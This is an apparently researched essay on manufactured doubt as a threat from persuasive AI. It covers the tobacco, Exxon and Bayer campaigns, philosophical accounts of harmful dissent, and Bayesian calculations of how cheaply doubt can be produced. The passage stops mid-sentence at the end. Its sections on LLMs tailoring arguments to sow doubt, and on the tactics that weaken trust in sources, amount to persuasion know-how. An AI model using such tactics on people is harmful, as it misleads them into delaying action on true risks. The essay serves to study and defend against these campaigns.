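# Manufactured doubt as a threat from persuasive AI

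## What is manufactured doubt, and what would make it a separate threat?

Manufactured doubt is the deliberate weakening of justified confidence in a claim by someone who gains from the uncertainty. The best-known examples come from tobacco companies, which spent decades disputing the evidence that smoking kills, and from fossil fuel interests, which later did much the same to climate science. The usual aim is delay, since people put off acting when they think a question is still open. AI systems that can argue fluently with anyone might be better at weakening true beliefs than at creating false ones. If they are, the usual defences against false claims may not be enough.

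In 1964, the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. A man who smoked a pack a day that year might have seen the headlines, coughed in the mornings, and never come to believe that cigarettes were safe. But if he had also heard that some scientists disagreed, he could conclude that "the science isn't settled" and keep smoking. SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking* quotes a Philip Morris memo from that January, in which Weissman wrote that the industry must soon give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". Doubt about the science could be such a crutch, even for a smoker who didn't believe cigarettes were harmless.

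Some smokers did come to believe that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Jesse Williams, a Portland janitor who took up smoking in the Army in the 1950s, "learned from watching television that smoking did not cause lung cancer", according to an Oregon Supreme Court ruling reported by Insurance Journal (2008). He died of the disease in 1997, after saying that the "cigarette people" had lied. The court said the industry's programme was meant to create doubt, so the same campaign can leave some people unsure and convince others of something false.

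### Credence, doubt and false belief

Jackson's *The relationship between belief and credence* sets out two ways philosophers describe what someone thinks of a claim. In the first, the person believes the claim, disbelieves it or withholds judgment. The second uses credence, which is how probable the person takes the claim to be, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* treats "credence", "degree of belief" and "degree of confidence" as synonyms.

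Suppose the smoker's credence that smoking causes lung cancer starts at 0.9, then falls to 0.5 when he hears about the scientists who disagree. Doubt is this lowered credence in a claim, without belief in any particular rival. The other 0.5 is spread over explanations he takes half seriously, perhaps 0.2 on city air, 0.2 on heredity and 0.1 on something nobody has thought of yet. If his credence fell to 0.05, he would disbelieve the claim and say that smoking does not cause lung cancer. A false belief is a high credence in anything untrue, so disbelief in a true claim is already a minimal false belief, the kind Williams picked up from television. A more specific false belief would be a credence of 0.9 that city air causes the cancers that doctors blame on cigarettes. For him to believe that, somebody has to supply the rival explanation and make it convincing.

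Everyday English doesn't clearly separate these states. Moon points out in *The Nature of Doubt and a New Puzzle about Belief* that someone who "doubts that" Sally will arrive on time leans towards thinking she won't, while someone "in doubt about whether" she will is undecided. Moon also argues that belief is compatible with some doubt, so Fred can believe it will rain tomorrow and still have a little doubt that it will. Suppose the smoker would quit only if his credence that cigarettes cause cancer stayed above 0.8. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 then keeps him smoking, although he still believes it and would say so in a survey.

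On Moon's account, a person has doubt when they believe they might be wrong, so doubt is not just a matter of their credence. A teacher who notices that attendance is good is probably less than certain of it, yet has no doubt about it, because the teacher never considered being mistaken. This may be the better account of the word, but a fall in credence is easier to measure, and a campaign needs that fall to change what people do.

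### A claim, a source, or evidence in general

The simplest case is doubt about a single claim, which leaves a person's other beliefs unchanged. Doubt about a source affects more beliefs, because it makes the person less confident in everything the source vouches for.

The fight over the "hockey stick" graph involved attacks on both a claim and its source. Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published the graph in 1998 and later extended it. It shows northern temperatures over several centuries, with a steep recent rise. In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) recount how Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, published two papers disputing the claim. In June 2005 Joe Barton, who chaired the House energy committee, targeted the source by writing to Mann to demand lists of funding sources, computer code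 and an account of his research history. Later someone stole emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia and publicised parts of them out of context. Biddle and Leuschner note that this attack was not based on any research.

Distrust of a source can do enormous damage even when no company has paid for it. Furman's review of *The Fight against Doubt*, a 2018 book by the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, describes how Thabo Mbeki, then South Africa's president, suspected mainstream AIDS scientists of at least implicit racism and turned to fringe ones instead. According to the review, 330,000 avoidable deaths followed.

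The widest target is evidence in general. Someone who has decided that any study can be bought and any photograph faked no longer changes their mind in response to evidence on any subject. They doubt true and false claims alike, including the campaigner's own, so this suits a campaigner who needs people to do nothing but is of little use to one who needs them to believe something in particular. This kind of doubt is also the hardest of the three to undo, because a good new study can restore credence in a claim but won't persuade someone who no longer trusts studies.

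### Honest dissent and the manufactured kind

Science depends on criticism, and the critics are sometimes right. Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* mentions Copernicus, as well as Marshall and Warren, whose theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers began as a marginal view. So we can't judge whether people are honest by whether they defend or attack the consensus. Harker uses the term "created controversy" for cases where experts broadly agree but the public sees deep uncertainty. The term describes the result well enough, but it doesn't help us tell which critics were acting in good faith.

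Biddle and Leuschner discuss a think tank opposed to regulation, the American Enterprise Institute, which offered $10,000 to scientists who produced results contradicting the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The offer seems wrong, but it is hard to explain why. Rewarding only one answer doesn't explain it, because scientists working within an established theory routinely try to get the results that the theory predicts. The political and financial motive doesn't explain it either, because the desire for money or fame can help science by spreading researchers over more lines of work. Biddle and Leuschner agree that dissent with *purely* political or financial motives would plausibly do harm, but a sincere sceptic can do the same harm, and motives are very hard to prove.

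Their own answer uses the idea of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis. When the hypothesis is that a product is dangerous, wrongly accepting it mainly hurts the producers (a producer risk), and wrongly rejecting it mainly hurts everyone else (a public risk). Dissent from a hypothesis harms inquiry, they argue, if all four of these things hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
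2. The dissenting research violates established standards of the field.
3. The research avoids producer risks at the expense of public risks.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical that somewhat mimics human estrogen, shows how this works. Among studies of low doses, 90% of those funded by government found a link with harm, while none of those funded by industry did. Some of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to estrogen, which made a harmful effect much harder to find. An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program had said that researchers should choose animals that respond to the kind of substance being tested. Every experiment has to balance the risk of false alarms against the risk of missed dangers. On this account, the studies that used the insensitive rats are biased because they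 struck that balance by breaking a rule that toxicologists share.

It may seem odd to put money and public harm into an account of what damages *knowledge*. Biddle and Leuschner reply with a comparison. A shoddy paper against Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative would do physics no harm, because no powerful interest would gain from promoting it and physicists could ignore it. Shoddy papers against the hockey stick ended up in congressional hearings. Mann described answering Barton's letters as a "major time sink", and other climate scientists have said that they soften their conclusions for fear of attack. (How far the fear has really changed the science is uncertain, as the two philosophers admit.)

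De Melo-Martín and Intemann do not think the conditions work. According to Miller, they object that doubts about childhood vaccines and about whether HIV causes AIDS run against the interests of drug companies, so two of the clearest cases of bad dissent fail the condition on producer risks. Miller concedes that this does not strictly refute Biddle and Leuschner's account, since they offered sufficient conditions and never claimed to cover every case. It still makes the account less useful. A test of financial interest alone does worse because it also catches the wrong people, such as Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety with investments in the vaccine industry, and a former IPCC chair with investments in alternative energy, both mentioned in Furman's review.

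The other objection, about standards, is more troubling. The two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule, because one sees signal where the other sees noise. The hockey stick dispute was almost exactly like this. Biddle and Leuschner complain that McIntyre and McKitrick threw out a real warming pattern as if it were noise. Specialists could settle that question, but newspaper readers could not.

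Several philosophers have tried to repair the account. Miller would ask whether the dissent came from a politically legitimate process, whether it spreads the risks of error fairly, and whether its standards of evidence allow for an unwelcome result. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, keeps the original four conditions but treats each as a matter of degree and weighs them together. *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2022) reduces the account to two conditions, skewed science and effective public dissemination. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would stop looking for such criteria. Their paper *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) calls the targeting of dissent "misguided and dangerous". Nash, in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science*, replies that leaving dissent alone can also be misguided and dangerous.

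Tobacco counts as manufactured doubt on nearly all of these proposals, but they mostly depend on facts that no reader can find in the argument itself, such as who bears the risk, who paid, and who arranged for the article to appear. A breach of standards may not show in the text either. Miller describes a company researcher who tested genetically modified corn on ladybugs and found that nearly all of them had died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. A reader who saw only the second experiment would see nothing wrong. A sentence like "no one has yet shown how smoke causes a tumour" might come from a careful reviewer or from a public relations firm, and in 1964 it could have been a fair remark from either.

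Checking for falsehoods gives limited protection against disinformation. Simion and Kelp (2026) argue in *On Conceptual Disinformation* that clever disinformation campaigns do not use false content, because people often see through blunt falsehoods and are much more vulnerable to subtly misleading material.

### What a language model adds

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text, the kind behind chatbots. It learns from a vast amount of writing to predict how a passage continues, and is then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. Someone who wants to persuade people can have an LLM write a message, such as an opinion piece or a letter to a regulator, which readers accept or reject as written. They can also have it talk with people and respond to each person's reasons. For example, if a smoker says that his doctor told him to quit, the LLM might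 reply with times when doctors were wrong.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) cites evidence that LLMs persuade by cogently presenting large amounts of relevant evidence, and raises the possibility that claims that merely look like facts would persuade people equally well. The format may also matter. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared conversations with bare hints and found that true claims had an advantage over false ones only in conversation, and only with people who were confident at the start.

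LLMs also make motives harder to infer. If a student trying to understand a study and a lobbyist trying to discredit it both ask a chatbot for the study's weak points, they may get the same paragraph, and a reader couldn't tell from it which of them had asked.

### Four tests

Security engineers plan defences around a threat model, a description of who might attack and how. For a persuasion campaign, it should specify the actor, the aim, the means, the condition of success and the harm. For manufactured doubt, the actor is anyone who loses when people act on a true claim, and the aim is usually to delay that action. The means might be an LLM. The campaign succeeds when enough people become too unsure of the claim to act on it, and the harm is whatever damage the delay causes. A campaign to spread a false belief could share the actor, the means and even the harm, so doubt needs its own threat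 model only if it differs in ways that matter to a defender, and there are four possible differences to consider.

One test is what counts as success. Someone spreading a false belief succeeds only if people end up holding a particular claim, while someone spreading doubt succeeds if they hold any rival claim or none. Doubt passes this test almost by definition, so passing it shouldn't count for much. The difference matters in practice only if many people behave like the smoker at 0.7, who still believes the true claim but no longer acts on it.

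A more demanding test is whether doubt is easier to produce than a false belief. It might take fewer arguments, weaker evidence or a less capable model, but it might not. If an LLM can talk people into a falsehood as easily as it can talk them out of a truth, doubt has no advantage in this respect.

Manufactured doubt may be harder to detect than a campaign for a false belief, because it can consist entirely of accurate statements and pointed questions. A campaign for a false belief has to state the false claim somewhere, and a fact-checker can find it. But investigators can also look for hidden funding or networks of fake accounts. Those methods might catch both kinds of campaign equally well, in which case the difference would be small.

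The last test is whether manufactured doubt needs different defences from false belief. This test should count the most, because the purpose of a threat model is to help defenders choose defences. Telling the smoker again that cigarettes cause cancer repeats a claim he has already heard and half believes, and a general warning to be sceptical of what he reads might even make him believe it less. Defenders can keep their current threat model if the measures that work against false beliefs also restore justified confidence, but they need a separate one if those measures fail against doubt or increase it.

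## How did industries create doubt before AI?

Tobacco companies left the fullest record of a doubt campaign, because whistleblowers and lawsuits exposed millions of pages of their files. Executives wrote down what they wanted the public to think, and sometimes why they settled for creating doubt when they would have preferred to convince people that smoking was safe. The files also show how much labour the campaign took.

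### The tobacco campaign

Sugar producers used the method before tobacco companies did. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes a foundation that the producers set up in 1943 to fund research supporting their position. When the tobacco companies formed a research committee 11 years later, they hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett.

Tobacco companies needed a committee because the evidence against cigarettes was growing. In 1950, a British study and an American study linked heavy smoking to lung cancer. In December 1952, *Reader's Digest* ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton", and the next year the American researcher Ernst Wynder reported that tobacco tar caused cancer when he painted it on the skin of mice. Cigarette sales dipped and tobacco share prices fell.

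On 15 December 1953, the leaders of the tobacco companies met John Hill, president of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, in New York. They agreed that no brand would advertise itself as safer than the others, according to court records cited by The Washington Times (2009). This removed a risk to the industry, because advertising one cigarette as "safer" would have implied to smokers that the others were unsafe.

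Hill thought that simply denying the risk would convince few people. He also distrusted advertising, because everyone knows it is self-interested, while science had a reputation for being disinterested. History News Network recounts that one of his staff worried that "some bright boy from Madison Avenue" might spoil the effort. Hill proposed that the industry sponsor medical research instead. PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* quotes the historian Allan Brandt, who points out that this "implied that existing studies were inadequate or flawed".

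On 4 January 1954, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people. They wrote that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about which was responsible, and that nobody had proved cigarettes were among them. They also said they believed their products were not injurious to health. But they used most of the advertisement only to urge readers to keep the question open, and they never said what did cause lung cancer.

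The Frank Statement's point about disagreement was close to the truth in 1954. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the federal judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists had not yet reached a consensus. A careful reader of the statement could therefore have had honest doubts. But Kessler also found that the companies recognised the link in their own documents during the years when they publicly denied it, which makes the campaign one of manufactured doubt.

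Clarence Cook Little, a respected scientist, headed the new Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC). Much of the research it funded was in immunology, genetics and virology, and had little to do with smoking. In 1954 the committee also sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers a pamphlet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, which collected the views of scientists who questioned the link between smoking and cancer. This comes close to selective sharing, which means passing on only the genuine research results that favour one side. The sceptics were real, but the committee made them look more numerous than they were.

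In 1969, someone at Brown & Williamson, a large American tobacco company, wrote a proposal containing the well-known line "Doubt is our product". The writer explained that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. The company chose doubt partly because it could not tell people that cigarettes were good for them. The writer called doubt the limit of the product and admitted that the company had no information to support such a claim.

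In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the tobacco industry's lobby group, the Tobacco Institute, described the strategy of the previous two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He called this a holding strategy that could not win. He wanted to give smokers and friendly politicians ready-made alternative theories, such as that some people are born both inclined to smoke and prone to cancer, because he had concluded that people find it hard to stay in doubt for long unless they have something else to believe. If he was right, doubt and false belief work better together than either does alone, which makes it harder to treat them as separate threats.

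Tobacco companies also needed to keep their position consistent across countries, because an admission in one country could be used in court in another. In June 1977, the heads of several of the largest companies met secretly at a country house in England, under the codename Operation Berkshire. Francey and Chapman (2000) used company files to reconstruct the meeting, and they describe an agreement never to concede that smoking causes disease. The companies then created an international committee to coordinate their position. Its successor, INFOTAB, supplied national trade associations with arguments.

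In the 1980s the dispute moved to secondhand smoke, and some of the industry's tactics no longer involved persuasion. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris used political and administrative manoeuvres, under the label "sand in the gears", to delay a risk assessment by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for two and a half years, until December 1992.

Philip Morris hired the consultancy APCO to set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which began work in 1993. This was astroturfing, the practice of presenting an organised campaign as the spontaneous opinion of ordinary citizens. APCO planned for the coalition to complain about many kinds of regulation, so that tobacco would be one grievance among several. The phrase "sound science" was useful because it is hard to oppose. It also let the campaign attack the studies that regulators rely on in general, rather than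 a single claim about smoke.

The companies kept most of this private until the 1990s. The first research based on their internal documents appeared in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, and the 1998 settlement between the companies and the American states made far more of the documents public. The settlement also dissolved three of the industry's research and lobbying bodies, including the TIRC's successor. The US government sued in 1999, and after a nine-month trial Kessler found the companies guilty of racketeering. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* notes that the ruling ran to 1,653 pages but imposed only minor sanctions, because an earlier appeal decision had limited what Kessler could order. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit largely upheld the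 ruling. It also confirmed that a half-truth can count as fraud if the speaker means it to mislead, so a campaign can be fraudulent even if each of its statements is accurate.

### What Exxon forecast and what it told the public

Oil companies had a different kind of evidence against themselves because they had made forecasts. Exxon employed climate scientists from the late 1970s, and its managers received estimates of how much burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared those estimates with the warming that followed. Depending on the scoring method, 63% to 83% of them were accurate. On average, the company's scientists projected warming of about 0.2°C per decade, and their projections were as good as those that universities and governments were making at the time.

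In October 1997, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. This was false, and any fact-checker could have caught it. Mobil made a more typical claim in a newspaper advertisement that month, saying that "the science of climate change is too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". A claim like this is much harder to fact-check because it doesn't name a temperature or a date, and because some things about the climate really were uncertain.

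Supran and Oreskes had earlier measured the gap between ExxonMobil's private and public statements. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2017), they sorted 187 documents from 1977 to 2014 by whether each one acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. About 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers did, but only 12% of the paid editorials in the *New York Times*. Doubt was expressed in 81% of the editorials.

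ExxonMobil objected that the original comparison mixed up two companies. Most of the early research was Exxon's, most of the paid editorials were Mobil's, and the two did not merge until 1999. The objection was fair, because Mobil could hardly hide what Exxon knew. In 2020, Supran and Oreskes separated the documents by company and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

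The Global Climate Coalition lobbied for oil, coal and car companies, among others. In 1995 its own scientific advisers wrote in a draft primer that the contrarian theories "do not offer convincing arguments" against the standard account of warming. The coalition removed that section before circulating the primer and continued to tell politicians that the science was unsettled.

In 1998 a team convened by the American Petroleum Institute, including people from Exxon and Chevron, drew up a communications plan. It defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science" and those uncertainties had become part of the conventional wisdom. Citizens did not have to believe that the sun was warming the planet, or that the planet was not warming. The plan is the clearest statement in either industry's files that success meant leaving people unsure.

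### Bayer and the bees

A disclosure from December 2026 shows a softer way of creating doubt. Bayer, the German chemical company, sells neonicotinoids, insecticides that scientists consider one of several causes of falling bee numbers. *Bayer's 'Feed a Bee' campaign was used to fight bee protections* (Boren, 2026) draws on documents that Boren obtained, written by Porter Novelli, a public relations firm that worked for Bayer. From 2012 to 2019, Bayer ran a "bee care" programme that asked the public to plant flowers, gave awards to beekeepers and held events for children. In 2017 it had a public relations budget of $1.6 million and spent less than $400,000 on grants for planting flowers.

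Porter Novelli wrote that it wanted to "shift the conversation from defending neonicotinoids" and to "court and neutralize" critics. Planting flowers probably does help bees, and people can do it without doubting any study. But someone who plants flowers for Bayer may come to think of hunger as the bees' main problem. The firm also attacked the evidence directly, calling the case against the insecticides "junk science" and saying that they do not harm honey bees when farmers follow the label.

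In its entries for an industry prize, Porter Novelli also boasted of helping to "combat anti-Ag laws in six states", against a goal of three. Bills to restrict neonicotinoids failed in Minnesota and Massachusetts in 2017, and public records show that Bayer or its trade association lobbied in both. This suggests the campaign may have helped defeat them, but many bills fail without such a campaign, and Porter Novelli had an incentive to exaggerate. The entries do not name the six states, and Bayer did not answer questions about which ones they were. The entries are much better evidence of the consultants' aims than of their results.

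### The tactics

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) identifies 28 tactics used by the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the maker of the weedkiller atrazine, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed climate science. All five attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated language such as "junk science", and sought influence over government.

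Goldberg and Vandenberg argue that these five tactics must be the most effective, but that doesn't follow. Companies can share ineffective tactics too, and the two researchers chose cases that were already notorious. They admit that honest campaigners use some of the same tactics. A public health charity, for example, also recruits famous doctors and sometimes exaggerates. The list is more useful for deciding what to look for in an investigation than for determining guilt.

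Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 publications on eight industries and grouped the tactics by where in the life of a scientific finding they apply. They describe five main strategies:

1. Companies influence which studies scientists carry out and publish. Sugar producers paid for research on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes that break up plaque, which drew attention away from eating less sugar, according to *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest*. Another version is biased production, which means funding many studies and publishing only the favourable ones.
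2. They influence how people interpret the evidence. The Marshall Institute gave the White House a report that blamed the sun for rising temperatures, and left out the data that pointed the other way.
3. They spread the favourable message through as many voices as possible, and ask the press for balance. In 1955 the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow gave the two sides of the cigarette question similar treatment on American television, after lobbying by the TIRC. False balance means giving two sides equal space when the evidence or the experts overwhelmingly favour one.
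4. They change the rules that regulators use to weigh evidence. In the 1990s Philip Morris promoted standards of "good epidemiology" under which regulators would disregard any exposure that less than doubled a risk. Living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by roughly a quarter, so the rule would have dismissed the evidence on secondhand smoke without anybody having to dispute a single study.
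5. They make themselves look trustworthy, often by hiding their part in the work. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes reports from the 1980s under the name of the International Advertising Association and an academic, J. J. Boddewyn, who did not disclose his ties to the industry in them.

The strategies reinforce each other. Experts in the third can cite studies from the first, and the rules in the fourth determine whether regulators have to consider what those experts say. Only the second and third strategies consist mainly of words, so an AI that writes well would be more useful for them than for the others, which depend on laboratories, contracts and access to officials.

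### How much of the delay did doubt cause?

*Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) argues that these campaigns delayed action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change, sometimes for decades. It shows that a small group of prestigious scientists, mostly physicists, took part in one dispute after another. *Doubt Is Their Product* (Michaels, 2008) makes a similar case about workplace poisons. Michaels, who later ran the US workplace safety agency, describes regulators who need firm evidence before they can issue a rule, and consultants who reanalyse every study until the evidence looks less firm. Doubt then delays rules almost automatically, even if the public never hears about the dispute.

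Nobody can say how many people would have quit smoking if Hill had never done public relations for the tobacco companies. Sales recovered after the scare of 1953, and the average American went from 3,344 cigarettes a year in 1954 to 4,025 in 1961, which is consistent with his campaign having worked. But the companies were also selling filter cigarettes and advertising heavily in those years, and nicotine is addictive.

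There is a serious argument that the delay would have happened anyway. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who agreed that smoking was a cause of lung cancer rose from about four in ten in 1954 to about seven in ten by 1969. Yet well over a third of adults still smoked at the end of the 1960s. Many of them must have accepted the evidence and carried on, because they were addicted or because everyone around them smoked. Historians who testified for the tobacco companies have gone further, arguing that the public had long heard frequent warnings. Critics answer that these historians ignored the industry's own records and so could not judge what the companies had done to weaken the warnings.

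Politics also protected the tobacco companies. Tobacco was a major crop in several southern states, whose members of Congress had reason to defend it whatever the science showed, and the companies gave generously to politicians. Congress did not give the US drug regulator power over cigarettes until 2009. By then hardly anyone still disputed that cigarettes kill, so doubt about the science can't explain the last part of that delay. In the "sand in the gears" affair, too, the companies got the delay that Landman and Glantz quantify by using procedure against the EPA, and they did not have to persuade its scientists of anything.

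Even so, addiction and custom can't explain every delay in regulation. Michaels discusses beryllium, a light metal used in nuclear weapons, whose dust scars the lungs. The US workplace limit dated from the late 1940s. Regulators proposed tightening it in 1975 but didn't do so until 2017, when they cut it to a tenth of its previous level. Workers weren't addicted to beryllium, and there was no popular custom to overcome. Manufacturers disputed the science for decades. The Energy and Defense departments also contributed to the delay by objecting to the proposal, because they feared losing their supply of the metal.

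The tobacco companies argued in court that the government had not shown that their statements mattered to anyone's decision to buy cigarettes. The D.C. Circuit held that a scheme to defraud is illegal whether or not it succeeds, so the government had to show only that a *reasonable* person would have cared about the information. The most thorough investigation of any doubt campaign therefore established what the companies did and knew, but not how many people smoked for longer because of the campaign.

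Doubt probably added to the delay, though nobody has measured by how much. It seems to have mattered most to people who wanted a respectable reason to put off a decision, such as the smokers Philip Morris hoped to give a "crutch" in 1964, or a senator with tobacco farmers among his constituents. In such cases doubt works together with addiction and donations, so it may be a mistake to ask which of them caused the delay. A campaign to create doubt might have little effect on people who have no other reason to wait.

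### What the campaigns found scarce

Industries struggled to find credible experts who would dispute the science. In 1998, the American Petroleum Institute's team planned to recruit and train five independent scientists, preferably without a long history in the climate debate, which suggests that reporters had grown used to the existing sceptics. Credible sceptics were scarce enough that industries shared them. Two physicists who disputed climate science, Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, had earlier worked for tobacco interests.

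Companies also had to pay such people. A Philip Morris memo includes a request for $6,000 for a report from Boddewyn, who separately agreed to testify before a parliamentary committee in New Zealand for $10,000 and a business-class fare. These sums are small for a tobacco company, but a campaign had to pay them again for each report and hearing, on top of paying for laboratories, lawyers and public relations firms. Goldberg and Vandenberg conclude that financial power is essential to manufacturing doubt. They also note that the internet has made it cheap to reach a huge audience, so money may already be less essential for the publicity than for the science.

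The TIRC also had to reply quickly to every new study, while journalists were still interested, and someone qualified had to read the study first. The TIRC and its successor kept up this work for more than 40 years.

The scientists and front groups also had to look independent, which became harder the more they were used. A review cited by Tobacco in Australia found that 76% of a toxicology journal's papers with tobacco-affiliated authors reached conclusions that served the industry, and none reached an unfavourable one. Several medical journals now refuse research that the industry pays for. In 2017 Philip Morris International nevertheless announced a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and promised it about $80 million a year. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* treats it as the latest in a series of purportedly independent bodies going back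 to the TIRC.

This kind of independence lasts only as long as the secret is kept, and secrets were hard to keep when the work needed so many people. Any scientist, consultant or copywriter on the payroll might keep a memo, testify or talk to a reporter. Porter Novelli's account of the Bayer campaign survived because the firm had entered its work for an award. Tobacco companies ran some research through their lawyers, partly to claim legal privilege over the results. In 2004 a court found that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers "at the highest corporate level" had violated its order to preserve evidence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

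## Is doubt logically cheaper to produce than belief?

Doubt seems easier to produce than false belief because people have to change their minds less. Part of this comparison can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how a rational person changes a degree of belief in response to evidence. The rule shows how strong the evidence must be to produce each.

### The distance to the threshold

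The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are a person's credence that a claim is true divided by their credence that it is false. A credence of 0.95 means odds of 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05), and a credence of 0.8 means odds of 4. When new evidence arrives, the person multiplies:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For evidence against the claim, it is simpler to divide the odds by the inverse ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is false than if it is true.

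Suppose a citizen correctly believes, with a credence of 0.95, that a solvent in her town's water causes cancer. She supports closing the factory it comes from as long as her credence stays above 0.8. The factory's owner could try to make her unsure about the solvent, convince her that it is safe, or convince her of another false claim, to which she now gives a credence of 0.05. The last column of the table shows how many independent arguments he would need for each goal, if every argument had a likelihood ratio of 2.

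| What the owner wants | Odds before and after | Likelihood ratio needed | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence in the true claim falls from 0.95 to 0.8 | 19 to 4 | 4.75 | 3 |
| It falls to 0.5 | 19 to 1 | 19 | 5 |
| Her credence in a false claim rises from 0.05 to 0.8 | 1/19 to 4 | 76 | 7 |
| She is 0.95 sure that the solvent is safe | 19 to 1/19 | 361 | 9 |

Doubt clearly takes the least evidence to produce. The ratios exaggerate the gap, though, because combining arguments multiplies their ratios. The owner needs only three or four times as many arguments of the same strength to reach a ratio of 361 as to reach 4.75, even though 361 is 76 times as large.

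Doubt is easier to produce than belief only because of where the threshold lies. If the citizen would support closing the factory at any credence above 0.2, the owner has to lower her credence to 0.2. That takes a likelihood ratio of 76, the same ratio needed to raise a false claim from 0.05 to 0.8. If the threshold is 0.05, he needs the full ratio of 361.

Thresholds depend on what is at stake. If acting has a fixed cost and prevents a larger loss when the claim is true, one should act when one's credence exceeds the cost divided by the loss. Closing a factory that employs half the town might cost 80% of the harm it prevents, so the threshold is 0.8. Boiling the water for a week costs perhaps 2% of the harm, so the citizen should boil it even if she thinks the solvent is almost certainly harmless. To stop her boiling it, the owner would need a ratio of 931. A little doubt can therefore be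 enough to block an expensive measure, but it is nearly useless against a cheap precaution.

### Weakening the source

Most people hold their scientific beliefs on somebody's authority, so the owner can also cast doubt on the agency that tested the solvent instead of disputing that the solvent is harmful. Suppose the citizen's credence that it is harmful was 0.5 before she read the agency's report, and she believed the agency was right 95% of the time. Its finding of harm then had a likelihood ratio of 19 and raised her credence to 0.95. Now somebody persuades her that there is an even chance that the agency's findings are no better than coin tosses. The chance that it would report harm becomes 0.725 if the solvent is harmful and 0.275 if it is not. The likelihood ratio drops to 2.6, her credence drops to 0.725, and she no longer supports closing the factory.

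Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describe partial trust in the same way. Their agent follows Bayes' rule but treats the source as a mixture of the one described to her and some other source, weighted by her trust. In the solvent example, the citizen stops supporting closure once her trust falls below two thirds. Her credence also depends on what she suspects the other source is like. If she thinks there is an even chance that the agency would report harm *whatever* it found, the ratio falls further, to 1.9, and her credence falls to 0.65.

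As the citizen loses trust in the agency, the likelihood ratio of its report moves towards 1, and her probability of harm falls back to 0.5. Losing trust can't take it any lower unless she comes to think that the agency reports the opposite of the truth. An attack on a source is therefore well suited to producing doubt, since it weakens every claim that rests on the source but gives no reason to believe anything else. The defence is to have several sources. If two independent agencies had each reported harm with a likelihood ratio of 19, her probability would be 0.997, and it would still be 0.95 if she lost all trust in one of them.

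Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon (2020), in *Merchants of doubt*, work out when such an attack benefits the company if the policy maker knows exactly what the company is doing. In their model, a campaign group knows how bad a pollution problem is. A moderate group lobbies only if the problem is severe, while a radical one lobbies regardless. The policy maker initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the group is radical. The company then pays for a public investigation and rigs it so that the investigators always call a radical group radical and call a moderate one radical half the time. Overall, they call the group radical 55% of the time. Because the policy maker allows for the rigging, that verdict raises her estimate only to 18%.

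That can still be enough. A severe problem always brings a warning, and a mild one brings a warning only if the group is radical, so the warning's likelihood ratio is 1 divided by her suspicion that the group is radical. The investigation lowers this ratio from 10 to 5.5. If she initially thought a severe problem was 30% likely, a warning would have raised that to 81% before the investigation, but now raises it to 70%. The company takes a risk, however, because if the investigators call the group moderate, she will fully believe the group's next warning and set the strictest policy.

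### Misleading people with true results

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model of the tobacco industry's methods to see whether they could work on people who reason correctly from the evidence they receive. It runs as follows:

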